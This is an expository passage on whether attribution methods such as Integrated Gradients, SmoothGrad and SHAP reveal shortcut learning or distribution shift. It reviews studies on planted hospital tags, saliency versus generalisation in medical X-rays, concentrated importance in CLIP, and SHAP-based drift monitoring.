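Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag knows which images to explain and where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions also help someone who has no such suspicion.

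As in the planted-feature tests described earlier, they added shortcuts to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut only if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85 percent of the time. They counted a model as normal only if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut.

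The table shows how similar the attribution maps were, measured by SSIM, for Integrated Gradients and the hospital tag. Identical maps score 1. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model, tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| The two models against each other, untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

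Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag when the model used it, but for dogs, it highlighted the tag almost as well when the model did not use it. With the plain gradient, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal than those of the model that used the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71. All four attribution methods in the 2022 study also did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. The study did not test SHAP, but the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with Gradient SHAP.

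The comparison on untagged images simulates a user who does not know about the tag and has no tagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no reliable warning. The SSIM scores are weak evidence for this, because a score of 0.35 means that the two models' maps differ considerably. A better argument is that the user has only one of the two models, so can't compare their maps, and that a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

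The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. It was 3 when participants saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps of a normal model gave it a median rating of 4.

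The maps may therefore have made people somewhat more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the bad model. The only group with a median of 2 had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that tests how much a model responds to a concept the user names, such as the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. The aeroplane padding is a real example, but researchers found it by grouping many maps after inspecting them individually had failed, and they still had to work out what the unusual group meant.

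### Better performance without better maps

If misplaced attributions are a sign that a model will generalise badly, training the model to generalise better should move its attributions to the right place. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this using images with masks that marked the relevant region.

The first experiment used artificial pictures in which the network had to tell one cross from two. The position of a small box also indicated the answer in training, but this relationship was reversed in the test. An ordinary network learned the shortcut and had an AUC of 0. Networks trained to ignore everything outside the masks did better, and those with higher AUCs also tended to have attributions that matched the masks more closely.

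They then tried two medical tasks. In the first, the network had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two centres. One centre supplied 90 percent of the diseased patients in training and only 10 percent in the test. In the second, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. This relationship was also reversed in the test.

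The table shows averages over ten training runs. Overlap compares the mask with the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, using as many pixels as the mask contains. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Training method | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
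| Shuffle the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the mask (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Match internal activations with and without shuffling (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

For hearts, shuffling gave the highest AUC but much less overlap than GradMask or ActDiff. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask's pneumonia AUC of 0.49 is about chance, which suggests that the network stopped relying on the reversed shortcut but learned little about pneumonia.

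The pneumonia result is limited evidence because all the overlaps are very low. If a mask covered a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.05. The maps may have been too poor for a change from 0.05 to 0.02 to mean much. Overlap with a mask also measures how closely a map agrees with an expert, not how faithfully it reflects the model. A map can match the mask while the model uses a shortcut such as contrast, because the shortcut can lie inside the mask.

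Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large shifts, but their results are still a strong reason not to replace an external test with a check of where attributions fall. Forcing a model to use the expert's region can also worsen its performance. When disease was equally common at both centres, ActDiff lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

### Concentrated importance inside CLIP

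Some researchers look for signs of robustness inside a network instead of in its input attributions. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) studied 39 image models, many of which used CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. A CLIP model can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a lion".

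The researchers measured how much of its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each model kept on five related collections, which include sketches and unusual views. This kind of robustness differs from resistance to worst-case changes in individual images. CLIP models trained on large, varied collections from the web were the most robust. Models trained only on ImageNet, including CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions, typically lost more than half their accuracy.

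The last layer of each image network produces a vector $h$, and a matrix $W$ converts it into a score for each class. A standard decomposition splits $W$ into separate directions $v_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. Crabbé and colleagues define the importance of a direction as

$$\text{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\cos(v_i, h^{(n)})\bigr|.$$

A direction is important if $W$ gives it a high strength and the vectors for the $N$ test images tend to point along it. The measure of concentration is the largest importance divided by the average importance. This ratio equals the top-1 share multiplied by the number of directions.

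All the robust CLIP models that had not been trained further on ImageNet had a direction that was far more important than the average. The non-robust CLIP models trained on ImageNet captions also had one, so having such a direction did not distinguish robust models from non-robust ones. In the non-robust models, its high importance probably came from a few large values of $\sigma_i$, which depend on how the network represents the class names and not on the images.

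A better indicator of robustness was the presence of a few components of $h$ that were much larger than the rest. Many robust models had them, and no non-robust model did. Some robust models lacked them, so their absence is only weak evidence that a model isn't robust. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that training on large and diverse data produces both the large components and the robustness, in which case one doesn't cause the other.

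Concentration of importance in a few internal directions is weak evidence that importance is also concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose a network classifies images only by their average brightness. One internal direction could carry all the importance, but every pixel contributes equally to the average, so every pixel of a uniformly grey image would get the same attribution against a black baseline. In two of the robust CLIP models, the most important direction responded to textures such as "meshed" and "perforated", which can cover a whole image. The importance score also describes a model across many images, whereas an input attribution divides a single prediction among its inputs.

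### Monitoring changes in SHAP values

After deployment, the true outcomes often arrive late or not at all, so a hospital cannot immediately measure its model's accuracy on new patients. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring the model's SHAP values, which don't require outcomes. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases of the same kind as the training data, and for the new cases.
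2. Train a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell from the SHAP values alone whether a case is old or new.
3. Measure this classifier's AUC on cases it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no difference. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's weights indicate which features' attributions have changed.

This method can be insensitive to changes that do not affect the model. For example, if a model never uses patients' postcodes, a change in postcodes leaves its marginal SHAP values unchanged. However, Mougan and colleagues used conditional SHAP values for their linear models, and these can change when an unused feature changes if that feature correlates with one the model uses.

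SHAP values can also reveal changes that don't show up in individual features. In one simulation, the outcome was the product of two independent features with mean zero, plus a little noise. The correlation between the features was then raised from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on each feature found no significant change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but the same kind of test on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. For a model that computes the product exactly, each feature's marginal attribution is $x_1x_2/2$, so its average rises from 0 to 0.1. The average prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, so monitoring the predictions could also have revealed the change.

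Later comparisons gave similar results. In his doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) gradually increased the correlation and checked how closely each indicator followed it. The SHAP method's correlation with the size of the shift was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a measure of change in the predictions and 0.18 for a classifier trained on the inputs. In a second test, he trained income models on census data without one ethnic group, then added that group to the new data in growing proportions. The SHAP method scored 0.98, but a plain statistical test on the inputs scored 0.99. SHAP's main advantage there was its ability to show which features were involved.

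The detector's AUC is hard to interpret because it depends on the income model and the type of detector. For one fixed mixture of old and new groups, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across these combinations, so no single threshold would suit them all.

A large change in attributions can also be harmless. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise and the model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. With the training data as background, the attribution of $x_1$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 for the training data and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the new data. A detector could use this difference to separate the two datasets perfectly, yet the model is equally accurate on both.

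Monitoring concentration would not detect this change. Each feature's mean absolute attribution rises from 0.25 to 1, so each still accounts for half of the global profile.

Attributions can also stay the same while a model's error rises, which follows from the argument about labels in the previous section. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true relationship changes from this to $x_1 + 2x_2$. The inputs, predictions and attributions stay the same, but the mean squared error rises by 2. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such a change or predict a loss of accuracy. In his thesis, Mougan Navarro detects one by training a second model on the new outcomes and comparing the two models' SHAP values, but anyone who has the new outcomes can measure the old model's error directly.

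An alarm from SHAP values is therefore most useful for deciding when to collect outcomes and which cases to examine. Estimating accuracy need not take many cases. If a model is right about 80 percent of the time, 400 randomly chosen new cases are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points.
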